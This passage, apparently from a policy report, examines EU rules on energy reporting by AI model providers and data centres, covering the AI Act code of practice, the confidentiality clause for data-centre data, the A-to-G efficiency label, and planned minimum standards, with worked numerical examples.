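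Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. This could work against his main complaint, because approving the Code before the form is changed would give the exemption a firmer legal basis than it has now.

The Ombudswoman opened her inquiry on 19 February 2026 as case 3162/2025/MIK, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to address the concerns about energy reporting and to clarify why it believed it could not assess individual elements of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act, and requested a first meeting by 20 March.

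The European Ombudswoman closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An Ombudsman cannot overrule the Commission or strike out part of a code, so the outcome adds political pressure but leaves the form unchanged. A court could settle whether the exemption is lawful, but someone would first have to bring a suitable case.

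### The Commission's study and a possible label

In 2024 the Commission invited bids for a study on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions and how to encourage more efficient models. The study is meant to estimate AI's current and future carbon footprint and to develop a framework for checking compliance with the Act's energy objectives.

The Commission held a consultation to inform the study from April to 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). It sought responses from companies of every size that develop or deploy AI, and from their suppliers. Including suppliers makes sense, because providers can enter "N/A" when they lack data that suppliers hold. The Commission asked how easily respondents could get the data needed to assess energy use and emissions, and which performance indicators would suit AI. It considers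 data on computing resources, electricity and hardware necessary for a full picture, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. For inference, the Code's form covers computing resources but not electricity.

The AI Office plans to publish an aggregated summary of the responses, without quoting respondents directly. This may encourage companies to be frank, but it will make it harder for outsiders to judge a supplier's reasons for withholding data.

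The study will also help the Commission design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. The label would be separate from the EU's planned label for data centres because it would rate the AI model or service rather than the data centre that houses it.

The designers of an energy label would have to decide what to rate. Suppose that model A uses 1 Wh per thousand tokens and answers a typical question in 300 tokens, while model B uses 0.5 Wh per thousand tokens but writes 2,000 tokens, most of them intermediate reasoning. Model B would rate better per token, but it would use 1 Wh per answer, compared with 0.3 Wh for model A. If B's extra reasoning gives the right answer more often, a buyer might reasonably prefer it despite the higher energy use, so the label would also need some measure of quality.

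The energy a model uses depends on the hardware it runs on, a problem that the Code's drafters avoided. A label could rate every model on the same reference chip, which would make models comparable but would ignore how well each company runs its service. Or it could rate the service as customers use it, which would reward good chips and busy servers but would depend on data that only the provider has. The second kind of label would be more useful to a university choosing between two chatbots. The Commission would need to update either kind of rating often, because the energy used for a given task has been falling quickly.

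### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. The Commission has been setting up the procedures for using it.

Draft rules would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026). Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the AI Office took one of those steps in 2030, for example, it would have until 2035 to impose a fine. The Code's ten-year rule on keeping old documentation would help, since a company's records should still exist when an investigator asks for them.

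The Commission has also opened three channels for reporting problems (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). The first is a general complaints tool for individuals and organisations. The second lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain that its provider has breached Articles 53 to 55, and the third lets eligible professionals report anonymously.

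The energy duty is in Article 53, so the second channel formally covers it. But companies that build on a model never receive the energy figures, so they could not know that a provider had left the field blank or entered "N/A" without justification. An employee who had seen the form could report it anonymously, so the whistleblower tool is probably more useful for energy.

Neither the draft rules nor the complaint channels deal specifically with energy. The AI Office requests documentation from providers, and confidentiality rules cover their answers, so it could ask every large provider for its training energy use this winter without any of the figures becoming public.

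## The EU database of data centres and its confidentiality rule

The EU also collects energy data on the buildings where AI models run. Since 2024, data centre operators have had to report to a European database every year, whereas AI developers have to provide their energy figures only when the AI Office requests them. The European Commission can see the figures for every facility and national governments can see those for facilities on their territory, but everyone else can see only totals and averages.

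### What operators report

The reporting duty comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive, which EU lawmakers revised in 2023. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets the detailed rules. It applies to data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power rating of at least 500 kW. A few of the most advanced AI racks could reach that threshold.

Each operator files a separate report for every site, and for every data centre it runs on a shared campus. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024. Since then they have been due every 15 May, and each report covers the previous calendar year. Operators report through a national scheme if the country has one, and otherwise directly to the European database.

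| What each data centre reports | What the public can see, by country and for the EU |
|---|---|
| Total energy used, with backup generators measured separately | Total energy |
| Energy used by the computing equipment | Average PUE |
| Water used | Total water, and average water per unit of computing energy |
| Waste heat that others reuse | Average share of energy reused |
| Renewable energy, from certificates, contracts and on-site plants | Average renewable share |
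| Power rating of the computing equipment | Total rating, and number of sites in each size class |
| Capacity of servers and storage | Nothing |
| Data traffic in and out | Nothing |
| Floor area, temperatures, refrigerants and services to the grid | Nothing |

The report has no field for emissions. The renewable share is a poor substitute because, like market-based accounting, it counts guarantees of origin the operator bought.

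The averages are weighted by energy use, which makes sense for a national figure but hides small, inefficient sites. If a country had one data centre that used 100 GWh at a PUE of 1.2 and another that used 10 GWh at 1.8, the published average would be about 1.25, and nobody could tell that the second site uses almost half its electricity for overhead.

Breakdowns by type or size of data centre appear only for categories with at least three sites, which stops readers from working out one site's figures. The regulation sets no such minimum for a country's total energy and water use. If only one data centre in a small country reported, the national totals would be that data centre's figures.

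### Who has reported

Only 36% of eligible data centres, around 770 out of an implied total of roughly 2,140, had reported by April 2026, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe. The investigation also reported that the Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. Ireland, one of Europe's main data centre hubs, missed the first two reporting rounds, according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

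With so many sites missing, it is hard to estimate total energy use from the published figures. Suppose the 770 facilities used 30 TWh between them. The true total would be about 83 TWh if the other 1,370 are just as large on average, or about 43 TWh if they are a quarter of the size. The published data don't show which estimate is closer, and neither includes data centres below the threshold.

Many operators have left out some or all of the required information because they classify it as business-confidential, according to the Uptime Institute, an advisory firm for the data centre industry. The institute wants the Commission to define which indicators qualify as confidential.

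People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it worries operators would stop reporting, despite being obliged to, if each facility's figures became public. The concern has some basis, since reporting depends on operators cooperating and on national authorities pursuing those that do not. But nearly two thirds of eligible sites did not report even when promised confidentiality. Even fewer might have reported without that promise, but it has not produced a usable count.

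### Why the database cannot show AI's share

The reports do not separate AI from other computing. A cloud data centre might run a chatbot and store hospital records, and its operator reports one energy figure for both. In a colocation data centre, where customers install their own machines in rented space, the operator may not know what the machines are doing.

The closest indicator is server capacity, which operators calculate from a standard benchmark called SERT. But as DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade association, pointed out before the rules were final, SERT does not capture accelerator performance. It also said that no SERT data exist for custom servers, which large technology companies often use. Operators need to report capacity only for servers installed since the regulation took effect.

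A Commission official with access to the individual reports could still make a decent guess at which sites house accelerators, since a site that draws a lot of power per square metre of computer room but reports little server capacity is probably full of them. The official could not tell whether those chips were used for training, inference, or other work such as scientific simulations and advertising systems. The public cannot make the same guess because the necessary figures are not published.

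The AI Act's documentation does not fill the gap because it describes models rather than data centres. An official could have records of a model's training energy and a data centre's annual electricity use, with nothing to connect them.

### What Article 5(5) does

Article 5(5) of the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and the member states to keep all information on individual data centres confidential. It also classifies that information as affecting the commercial interests of owners and operators, citing the exceptions for such interests in two EU laws on access to information. One law covers requests to EU institutions, and the other covers requests to national authorities for environmental information.

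The second part makes the clause unusual. If someone who lives near a data centre asks the national energy agency how much water it uses, the agency would normally have to consider whether releasing that number would harm the company, and whether the public interest in knowing it outweighs that harm. Article 5(5) answers the first question in advance, and its instruction to the agency seems to make the second irrelevant.

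The Commission has encouraged that reading. In early 2025 a senior official emailed national authorities to stress that they were "obliged to keep confidential" the data on individual sites, according to Schmidt and Joyner.

Article 5(5) fits poorly with the directive it is supposed to implement. The directive tells member states to make operators publish the information about their data centres, except where laws on trade secrets and confidentiality protect it. Article 5(5) instead makes confidentiality the default for the copies that the authorities hold. It does not bind the operators, though, so a member state could still require them to post their figures on their own websites.

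### How the clause got into the regulation

The Commission's draft of December 2023 already limited publication to aggregated data but did not mention requests for access to the unpublished data. During the consultation that followed, Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same new paragraph to cover such requests. The final text of March 2024 contained it almost word for word, as Schmidt and Joyner revealed in April 2026.

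The submission from DIGITALEUROPE makes it possible to check what else the industry asked for.

| Request from DIGITALEUROPE | Outcome in the 2024 regulation |
|---|---|
| Treat each site's data as confidential, including when someone requests access | Adopted with small changes |
| Add a recital (an introductory paragraph giving reasons) to justify this | Adopted in similar words |
| Delete all reported data within two years | Not adopted |
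| Drop ten indicators, including floor area, refrigerants and data traffic | Two dropped: battery time and cooling capacity |

The Commission changed the confidentiality paragraph only slightly. It left out a reference to the ratios it calculates from the data, such as PUE, and specified that the clause covers individual data centres. Danfoss and Siemens, members of the association that sell cooling and energy-management equipment, disagreed with the request to drop indicators.

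The Commission denied copying the lobbyists' text, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official added that it had received many comments on the topic and had, as usual, adopted a text reflecting them.

That defence is partly right, because even the December draft would not have given the public a table of individual sites in the database. But people can still request information that isn't published, and the industry wrote its paragraph to deal with those requests. *Copy, paste, govern*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, compares the two versions, which are too similar to be a coincidence.

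Adopting a sentence from a consultation response is not improper in itself, since the point of consulting is to get better drafts. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* notes that the Commission rejected other suggestions from both organisations and received more than a hundred submissions and papers during its preparations. However, it reports finding no detailed explanation from the Commission for Article 5(5), which is a bigger problem than where the wording came from.

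### Competitors and attackers

Microsoft argued in its submission, as quoted by Landmark Chambers, that disclosing energy and traffic figures would show rivals which markets are growing fastest and so where to invest. DIGITALEUROPE said that a competitor who knew the number of racks could work out what hardware a cloud company uses and what services it sells, and that the risk grows when all the indicators are available together.

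Microsoft argued that attackers would learn from a site's bandwidth how much traffic they need to overwhelm it. It also feared that energy and traffic figures would lead them to strategically important locations, including discreet sites that hold government data.

These arguments for confidentiality are much stronger for some indicators than for others. There is a good case for withholding bandwidth, which is useful to an attacker and has little bearing on environmental impact. The case is weaker for yearly totals of electricity or water use, because rivals can already learn a good deal about a large data centre from planning applications, grid connection requests and satellite images. Microsoft itself now publishes power and water metrics for individual data centre locations, which suggests that such numbers are not always too dangerous to release.

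The case for secrecy may also soon weaken. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March of that year, would end the collection of figures on data traffic, the best example of information to keep secret, partly because operators had trouble reporting them. It would also exempt data centres that exclusively serve defence and civil protection. Most of the remaining information would be about energy, water, heat and buildings.

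Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency and is taking further steps towards it while protecting confidential business information. DIGITALEUROPE did not respond to them.

### Weighing each request

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Their main concern is that it could breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The EU and all its member states are parties to it. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, said, "In two decades, I cannot recall a comparable case."

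The convention allows authorities to protect commercial information, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. Landmark Chambers cites two decisions on whether a legislator can do this weighing once, in advance, for a whole category of data.

In a 2010 judgment, C-266/09, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh the interests in each case. Legislators may set general criteria to help them, provided that the authorities still examine each request. The barristers call the case Commission v Netherlands, but the Court was answering questions from a Dutch court in a dispute over pesticide data.

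The other comes from the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, which reviews whether parties comply with the treaty. Slovakia's nuclear regulator had drawn up a list of sensitive information that officials could never release. The Committee found that declaring whole categories of environmental information unconditionally confidential was incompatible with the convention.

Article 5(5) looks a lot like the Slovak list. The Commission's best reply would be that the clause only settles whether a commercial interest exists and leaves authorities free to decide that the public interest outweighs it, which would make it the kind of general criterion the Court allows. The clause's second sentence could support this reading, but the first, which requires authorities to keep everything confidential, is much harder to reconcile with it. The official's email did not mention weighing the two interests.

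The convention's separate exception for public security does not justify the clause either. Landmark Chambers points out that the Commission did not rely on it, only on commercial interests.

Under EU law, the public interest in disclosing information on emissions into the environment overrides commercial interests, according to Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate*. This rule could settle part of the dispute without weighing the two interests against each other, but it is uncertain whether it covers data centres' reports. The case is strongest for data on fuel burned in backup generators, which release their exhaust on site. It is harder to make for electricity data, because the emissions occur at power stations that may be hundreds of kilometres away.

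A court could test the confidentiality rule if someone challenged a refusal to release data. Papaevangelou has asked the Commission for the 2023 and 2024 data on each facility with the names removed, after the Commission raised commercial confidentiality in response to an earlier request. Anonymous data would let a researcher compare the efficiency of large and small sites. It would not help a neighbour asking about a particular site's water use, and the biggest sites might be recognisable from their size alone.

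### The 2026 revision and the complaint

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, asking her to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). They also asked whether the Commission had ever carried out a legal analysis of it. They wrote then because the Commission was already amending the 2024 regulation to create an energy label for data centres.

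The March draft of that amendment kept Article 5(5) but added one exception, for information on the label, and only in the form shown there. If the label shows a data centre's efficiency class, the class is public, but the underlying energy and water figures stay confidential.

A revised draft followed in July. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, lists the main changes, which concern how to calculate the ratings and which electricity counts as clean, but none to the confidentiality rule. On 21 September the European Commission published the text that it sent to the Parliament and the Council, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026).

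The new scheme still leaves out the actual figures for each site's grid demand, water use and waste heat, according to *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, published by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports on 30 September 2026. The newsroom argues that efficiency ratios conceal more than they reveal, and that the Commission is breaching the convention both in the law it has made and in how it applies that law.

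Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a ratio, so a data centre that uses 1,000 GWh a year can have the same PUE as one that uses 10 GWh, but only the larger one is likely to need a new power line. For people deciding whether to object to a planning application, the size of the demand matters at least as much as the efficiency.

The Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the September text, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). They can reject a delegated regulation but cannot amend it, so members who wanted to remove the secrecy clause would have had to reject the label as well.

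The complaint to the Compliance Committee avoids that choice, but the Committee often takes years to reach its findings and cannot strike down an EU law. It has already found the EU in breach of other parts of the convention five times, and two of those cases are still open, according to Transparency International EU. A finding against Article 5(5) would help mostly by giving a court or a future Commission a reason to drop it.

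### The United States

The United States has no general federal requirement for data centres to report their energy use, so it has no national database to publish or keep confidential. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced the best-known estimate of US data centre consumption, 176 TWh in 2023, largely from equipment shipment data.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, can order companies to answer its surveys. In early 2024 it required cryptocurrency miners, which run one kind of data centre, to report their electricity use. A mining company and a Texas trade group sued, and within weeks the agency abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

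State law can fill some of the gap. California's SB 253 will produce public emissions reports from large companies, which is more than the EU database offers about any named operator. But a firm with thirty data centres would publish only company-wide totals. An American regulator would probably have to ask a particular data centre's utility to find out how much electricity the site uses.

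## The EU's A-to-G label for data centres and the planned minimum standards

From August 2027, people in the EU should be able to look up a named data centre's ratings for energy and water efficiency. Each rating will be a letter from A to G, as on a refrigerator's label, but the confidentiality clause will still keep the underlying figures hidden. The European Commission adopted the rating scheme on 21 September 2026 and opened a consultation the same day on minimum standards, which would force the least efficient sites to improve.

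The regulation enters into force 20 days after the EU publishes it in its Official Journal, unless the Parliament or the Council rejected it or asked for more time during the two-month scrutiny period.

### How the database grades a site

The scheme covers data centres that have to report. The European database calculates each label automatically from the operator's annual report. It must issue the first labels by 15 August 2027, and each is valid for a year. Linklaters explains that operators of sites below 500 kW or still under construction can take part voluntarily, though operators of inefficient sites have little reason to do so.

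One letter is for PUE and the other is for water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of fresh water a site takes in for each kWh its computing equipment uses.

| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | Up to 0.1 |
| B | Above 1.15, up to 1.25 | Above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | Above 1.25, up to 1.35 | Above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | Above 1.35, up to 1.5 | Above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
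| E | Above 1.5, up to 1.7 | Above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | Above 1.7, up to 1.9 | Above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | Above 1.9 | Above 1.0 |

These bands come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a March draft, and the July revision did not change them. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* gives the same limits for classes A and G in the adopted regulation. Google's reported PUE of 1.09 would be rated A, and the 1.45 assumed for AI services in the CLEER dashboard would be rated D.

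Small changes in how operators measure energy can move a site between classes. Since July the rules have required them to meter computing energy at the rack instead of at the distribution units that feed the racks. Suppose a site uses 125 GWh in total and its distribution units record 100 GWh, for a PUE of 1.25 and a B. If 1 GWh turns into heat in the wiring before it reaches the racks, the new method gives 125 ÷ 99 = 1.26 and a C. Metering at the rack therefore raises PUE, although Linklaters expects the change to improve PUE values. A second change helps some operators, who can now subtract the energy they use to raise waste heat to a temperature that others can use.

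The label also shows, without grading them, the site's location, its size category, whether it can adjust its demand to help the grid, and whether it is ready to reuse waste heat. The readiness test is weak, since a site that vents all its heat outdoors can pass. The label also lists the sources of the site's electricity, under rules that the Commission substantially rewrote before adopting them.

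### New chips and a worse grade

A hypothetical site uses 10 MWh for computing and 2 MWh for cooling and other overhead, so its PUE is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2, which is class B. The operator then installs new chips that do the same work with 5 MWh. Overhead falls too, but only to 1.5 MWh, because transformers, lighting and backup systems use some electricity however hard the servers work. Total use falls from 12 to 6.5 MWh, a saving of 46%, but the PUE rises to 6.5 ÷ 5 = 1.3 and the site drops to class C.

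A wasteful change can also improve the PUE. Suppose the operator keeps the old chips and leaves some idle servers running, which adds 2 MWh of computing energy and 0.2 MWh of overhead. Total use rises by 18% to 14.2 MWh, while the PUE improves to 14.2 ÷ 12 = 1.18.

PUE has these faults because it counts all the electricity that reaches a server as useful. It still helps identify bad cooling and oversized power equipment, which were common when the industry adopted the measure. But in a modern AI data centre, overhead may be a tenth of total electricity use, and the energy per answer depends mostly on what happens inside the racks. Many of the newest AI sites will probably get an A or a B, whether their accelerators are busy or idle.

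Uptime Institute advises data centre operators, and its *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) calls the label broadly acceptable to them but criticises it for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment. This is hard to fix at present because the EU's measure of server capacity does not capture the performance of accelerators, so the Commission cannot calculate electricity use per unit of useful work. The Commission must review the scheme by 31 December 2028 and every three years after that. The review will consider indicators for computing equipment, a single combined score, and certification or auditing of some of the data.

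Auditing matters because operators supply the data that determine their own grades. Operators with poor figures also have a reason not to report, since the database cannot label a site without data. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, cites an unnamed Commission official who said that only half of the 770 data centres required to report did so in 2026. This conflicts with the earlier count, in which 770 sites had reported out of more than 2,000. On either count, many sites that should have a label in 2027 will not get one unless reporting improves.

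### Why the label rates ratios

A scale based on total electricity use would mostly rank data centres by size. A badly run 1 MW facility would score better than a well-run 100 MW one, even though moving the large site's work to a hundred such small facilities would use more electricity. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the regulation is meant to let people compare data centres in the same area or with similar characteristics. A ratio suits that purpose better than a total.

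The Commission also based the label on data that operators already report, so that it would put no extra burden on them or on governments, according to the draft quoted in DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026). Operators wanted ratios too. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a group of operators that have made voluntary climate commitments, accepts PUE, WUE and the renewable share as suitable measures in *A Rating Scheme for Data Centres* (2025). The Pact objected to grading sites on the share of energy they reuse, because that does not measure how efficiently they operate. The objection is reasonable, since a site's chance of selling its heat depends on whether anyone nearby wants it.

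Despite these reasons, the label could still print total energy use beside the grade. The EU's refrigerator label shows both the letter and the kWh per year, so a buyer can see that a huge class B refrigerator may use more electricity than a small class D one. The data centre label gives only a size category instead of a total.

Investors and officials are the most likely users of the label. The law firm Linklaters expects banks to consult it for green loans and governments for purchasing, and the Commission intends to use the ratings in sustainability assessments under its planned Cloud and AI Development Act. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, thinks operators will probably have to show their labels to third parties. The label will be less useful to a university that buys chatbot subscriptions, because the provider may spread requests over many data centres, and a label for one of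 them would not help the university work out the energy used by a single answer.

### Finland, Spain and the water trade-off

Cooling takes less energy where the air is cold. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology firms, complains that the scheme applies the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain. In *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026), the CCIA acknowledges that the label will come with a document explaining the effect of local weather, but points out that the document cannot change a site's grade.

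Take three data centres that each use 100 GWh a year for computing. The figures are illustrative.

| Site | PUE | WUE | Grades (energy, water) | Overhead | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, cooled by outside air | 1.12 | 0.05 | A, A | 12 GWh | 5,000 m³ |
| Southern Spain, dry cooling | 1.30 | 0.05 | C, A | 30 GWh | 5,000 m³ |
| Southern Spain, evaporative cooling | 1.18 | 0.90 | B, F | 18 GWh | 90,000 m³ |

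Evaporative cooling removes heat by evaporating water, which takes less electricity than running chillers. In the example, it saves the Spanish operator 12 GWh a year but uses 85,000 cubic metres of water, or about 7 litres for each kWh saved. The CCIA is right that a better water grade can mean a worse energy grade and, on a grid that burns fossil fuel, higher emissions. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how scarce water is in the area and how carbon-intensive its electricity is, but neither affects the grades.

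But adjusting the grades for climate would hide real differences between sites. The Spanish sites use more electricity or more water than the Finnish one for the same work, and a company choosing where to run a flexible workload, such as training a model, should know that. If the scale made allowances for heat, sites in both countries could get an A. The Commission says people should mainly compare sites within a region. This is sensible for someone choosing between two data centres in Madrid, since both have the same climate. Investors comparing countries will have to read the explanatory document, but some will look only at the letter.

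Microsoft asked for looser water classes in a July filing in Germany's lobbying register, according to CircleID. It proposed a best class below 0.3 litres per kWh and a worst class above 2.0, because climate, cooling technology and geography all affect water use. The Commission did not adopt this scale. A site using 0.25 litres per kWh gets a C under the Commission's classes but would have earned the top grade under Microsoft's. The industry had more success with the rules on clean electricity.

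### Two ways to count green certificates

The March draft limited which guarantees of origin, the EU's energy certificates, could count towards a data centre's renewable share. A certificate had to come from the same electricity price zone and the same 15 minutes as the site's consumption, where certificates with that detail were available. The generating plant also had to be no more than ten years old. Long-term contracts already in place by 15 May 2026 were exempt from the rule until they ended or came up for renewal.

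Operators and technology companies argued that this would raise their costs, according to CBINEWS's *欧盟放宽数据中心排放评级规则，行业游说似乎比减排更有效* (2026), a Chinese trade site's summary of Financial Times reporting. In July the Commission split the test into two indicators, both shown on the label. The basic indicator accepts a certificate from any price zone connected to the data centre's own and doesn't require matching in time. A data centre in Poland, where coal still supplies much of the electricity, can therefore claim wind power from southern Sweden, because a cable joins the two zones. The second indicator, for new capacity, still requires matching in time and recent plants.

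The two indicators can differ widely for the same site. The data centre described earlier uses 100 GWh a year and buys 100 GWh of solar certificates, but can use only 40 GWh of that output as the solar farms generate it. It would score 100% on the basic indicator but at most 40% on the new-capacity indicator, or zero if the solar farms were too old.

Mereu argues that this lets fossil-powered data centres earn high ratings by buying certificates, which is only partly right. The two letters depend only on PUE and WUE, so a site that runs entirely on coal power could get an A for both without buying any certificates. Certificates do affect the clean-energy percentage beside the letters, and 100% on the basic indicator will impress readers who do not know about the stricter one. Publishing both indicators is still better than publishing only the basic one, and it resembles the two market-based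 figures that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's board favours.

A separate dispute over nuclear power had delayed the label by June, according to Stan (2026) in *EU tells Big Tech*. The March draft counted only renewables. The July draft added a "low-emission energy factor" that includes nuclear power and appears separately on the label, so a site supplied by a nuclear plant can now show this without calling the electricity renewable. The CCIA dislikes the factor because it is not part of any international standard and leaves out clean hydrogen, battery discharge and geothermal power. The objection about geothermal power is puzzling, since EU law already classes it as renewable.

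### The planned minimum standards

The label allows an operator to run a class G data centre, but minimum standards would not. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*, stresses that the consultation, open until 14 December 2026, only gathers evidence. The limits under discussion, as Mereu reports them, correspond roughly to these classes on the label.

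| Measure | Limit | Equivalent on the label |
|---|---|---|
| PUE of existing sites, by 2030 | Below 1.5 | D or better |
| PUE of new sites, as designed | Below 1.3 | A, B or the better half of C |
| PUE of new sites, within three years of opening | Below 1.4 | C or better, and the best of D |
| Water use, by 2030 | 0.4 litres per kWh | C or better |
| Renewable share, by 2030 | 100% | No grade |

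New sites get a looser PUE limit in operation than at the design stage because they open partly empty. Suppose a building has a fixed overhead of 1 MW, plus 0.15 MW for every megawatt of computing. When full, with 10 MW of computing, it needs 2.5 MW of overhead and has a PUE of 1.25. With 4 MW of computing, it needs 1.6 MW of overhead and has a PUE of 1.4. The PUE must be below 1.4 within three years, so the operator would have to fill more than 40% of the building by then.

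PUE can rise even when a site's electricity use falls, and this weakness is more serious in a legal limit than on a label. With 5 MW of servers, the same building has a PUE of 1.35. If the operator replaces them with chips that do the same work on 2.5 MW, the site's total demand falls from 6.75 to 3.9 MW, but its PUE rises to 1.55, which would put it over the limit for existing buildings. An AI company would probably fill the space with more chips, which would lower the PUE and raise electricity use again. An operator whose workload is not growing would find it harder to meet the limit, and the Commission could help by exempting sites whose total use has fallen.

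The limit would save some energy at old, inefficient sites. A site that uses 10 GWh for computing at a PUE of 1.8 would have to cut its total from 18 to 15 GWh, a saving of 17%. But the effect on the EU's total would be modest. Data centres in the EU used 68 TWh in 2024, and the Commission expects 114 TWh by 2030. If the average PUE in 2024 was 1.4, overhead was about 19 TWh, so even eliminating it would not offset the 46 TWh of growth. Teresa Ribera, who leads the Commission's environmental policy, said that "tripling our data centre capacity cannot mean tripling the pressure on our grids", but limits on overhead can contribute only a little to that goal.

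The renewable requirement may be the cheapest to meet, although it sounds the most demanding. Data centres that report to the EU already average 87% renewable energy, weighted by energy use, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. If that average held for the whole sector, covering the other 13% of 68 TWh would take about 8.8 million certificates. At the illustrative $3 each used earlier, the sector would pay around $27 million a year, a tiny fraction of its electricity bill. If the Commission accepts annual certificates for this standard, the reported share will reach 100% with very little new wind or solar power built. Requiring the share to come from the new-capacity indicator would add far more, at a much higher cost.

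Industry groups disagree about whether to have standards. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) opposes them at this early stage. Reporting is so patchy that nobody can say how many sites a limit of 1.5 would catch, which is an argument for its position. But it had earlier asked the Commission to delete all the reported data within two years, which would have made the number harder to find out. Matt Pullen, who chairs the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, told the energy trade publication Enlit that the Pact supports well-designed standards that remove the worst performers from the market, but he called the current proposals "confused".

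### When the standards could bind

Mereu expects the standards to become legally binding in the second quarter of 2027. However, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), from ManagEnergy, an EU programme for local energy agencies, reports that the Commission plans to publish its legislative proposal in that quarter. The Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a law, which often takes more than a year. In November 2025, before the consultation opened, Uptime Institute expected the final values between late 2027 and early 2028 (*EU label and performance value proposals move ahead*, 2025).

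The European Commission's preparations fit the later dates. The Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres* describes a supporting study that began at the end of January 2026 and will last about 24 months. The study will still be under way when the Commission makes its proposal, so the proposal will have to rely on interim results and the first two rounds of reporting. If a law passes in 2028, owners of existing buildings will have about two years to meet the 2030 limits, and replacing the cooling system in a data centre that cannot shut down may take most of that time.

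### National limits

Some countries already limit PUE. New data centres in the Netherlands must have a PUE of 1.2 or less, according to Mereu, which is stricter than the EU's planned design limit of 1.3. This limit is easier to meet in the Dutch climate than it would be in Spain. It probably has little effect on the largest companies, since Google's average is already well below 1.2, and more on smaller operators who might otherwise spend less on cooling equipment. The upgraded site in the first example, with a PUE of 1.3, would fail the Dutch limit even though it uses 46% less electricity than the version that passes.

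Germany's Energy Efficiency Act went further by including existing data centres. The version the Bundestag passed in 2023 gave them until July 2027 to reach a PUE of 1.5 and until July 2030 to reach 1.3. Data centres opening from July 2026 had to reach 1.2 within two years. The Act also required operators to cover half of their electricity use with renewable power from 2024 and all of it from 2027. The share is counted over the year, so annual certificates are enough.

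None of the German PUE deadlines has arrived, so the Act provides no evidence yet on whether owners of older buildings can meet a limit or how much it would cost. The Commission plans to propose its own limits in the second quarter of 2027, just before the first German deadline on 1 July.

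## Conditions for connecting data centres to the grid in Ireland, Texas and Ohio

A data centre's grid connection caps the electricity it may draw, which a PUE limit such as Germany's does not. Few sites can open without a connection, so a regulator or utility can set conditions before the operator has built anything. Ireland requires new data centres to provide their own power plants and contract for new renewable power. Texas can disconnect them from the grid in an emergency, and a utility in Ohio charges them for the capacity they reserve even if they never use it.

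### Why connections around Dublin stalled

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. Homes used 28% in 2025. Data centres' consumption rose another 10% that year to about 7.7 TWh, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026).

About 97% of Irish data centres are in Dublin, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*. They located there because the city had spare grid capacity, which they have since filled. That capacity came from high-voltage lines the state built into Dublin in the 1970s and 1980s, including two from the Moneypoint power station on the west coast. *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), by the high-voltage grid operator EirGrid, puts contracted data-centre demand at more than 2 GW,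 compared with peak demand of about 7.5 GW for the whole island.

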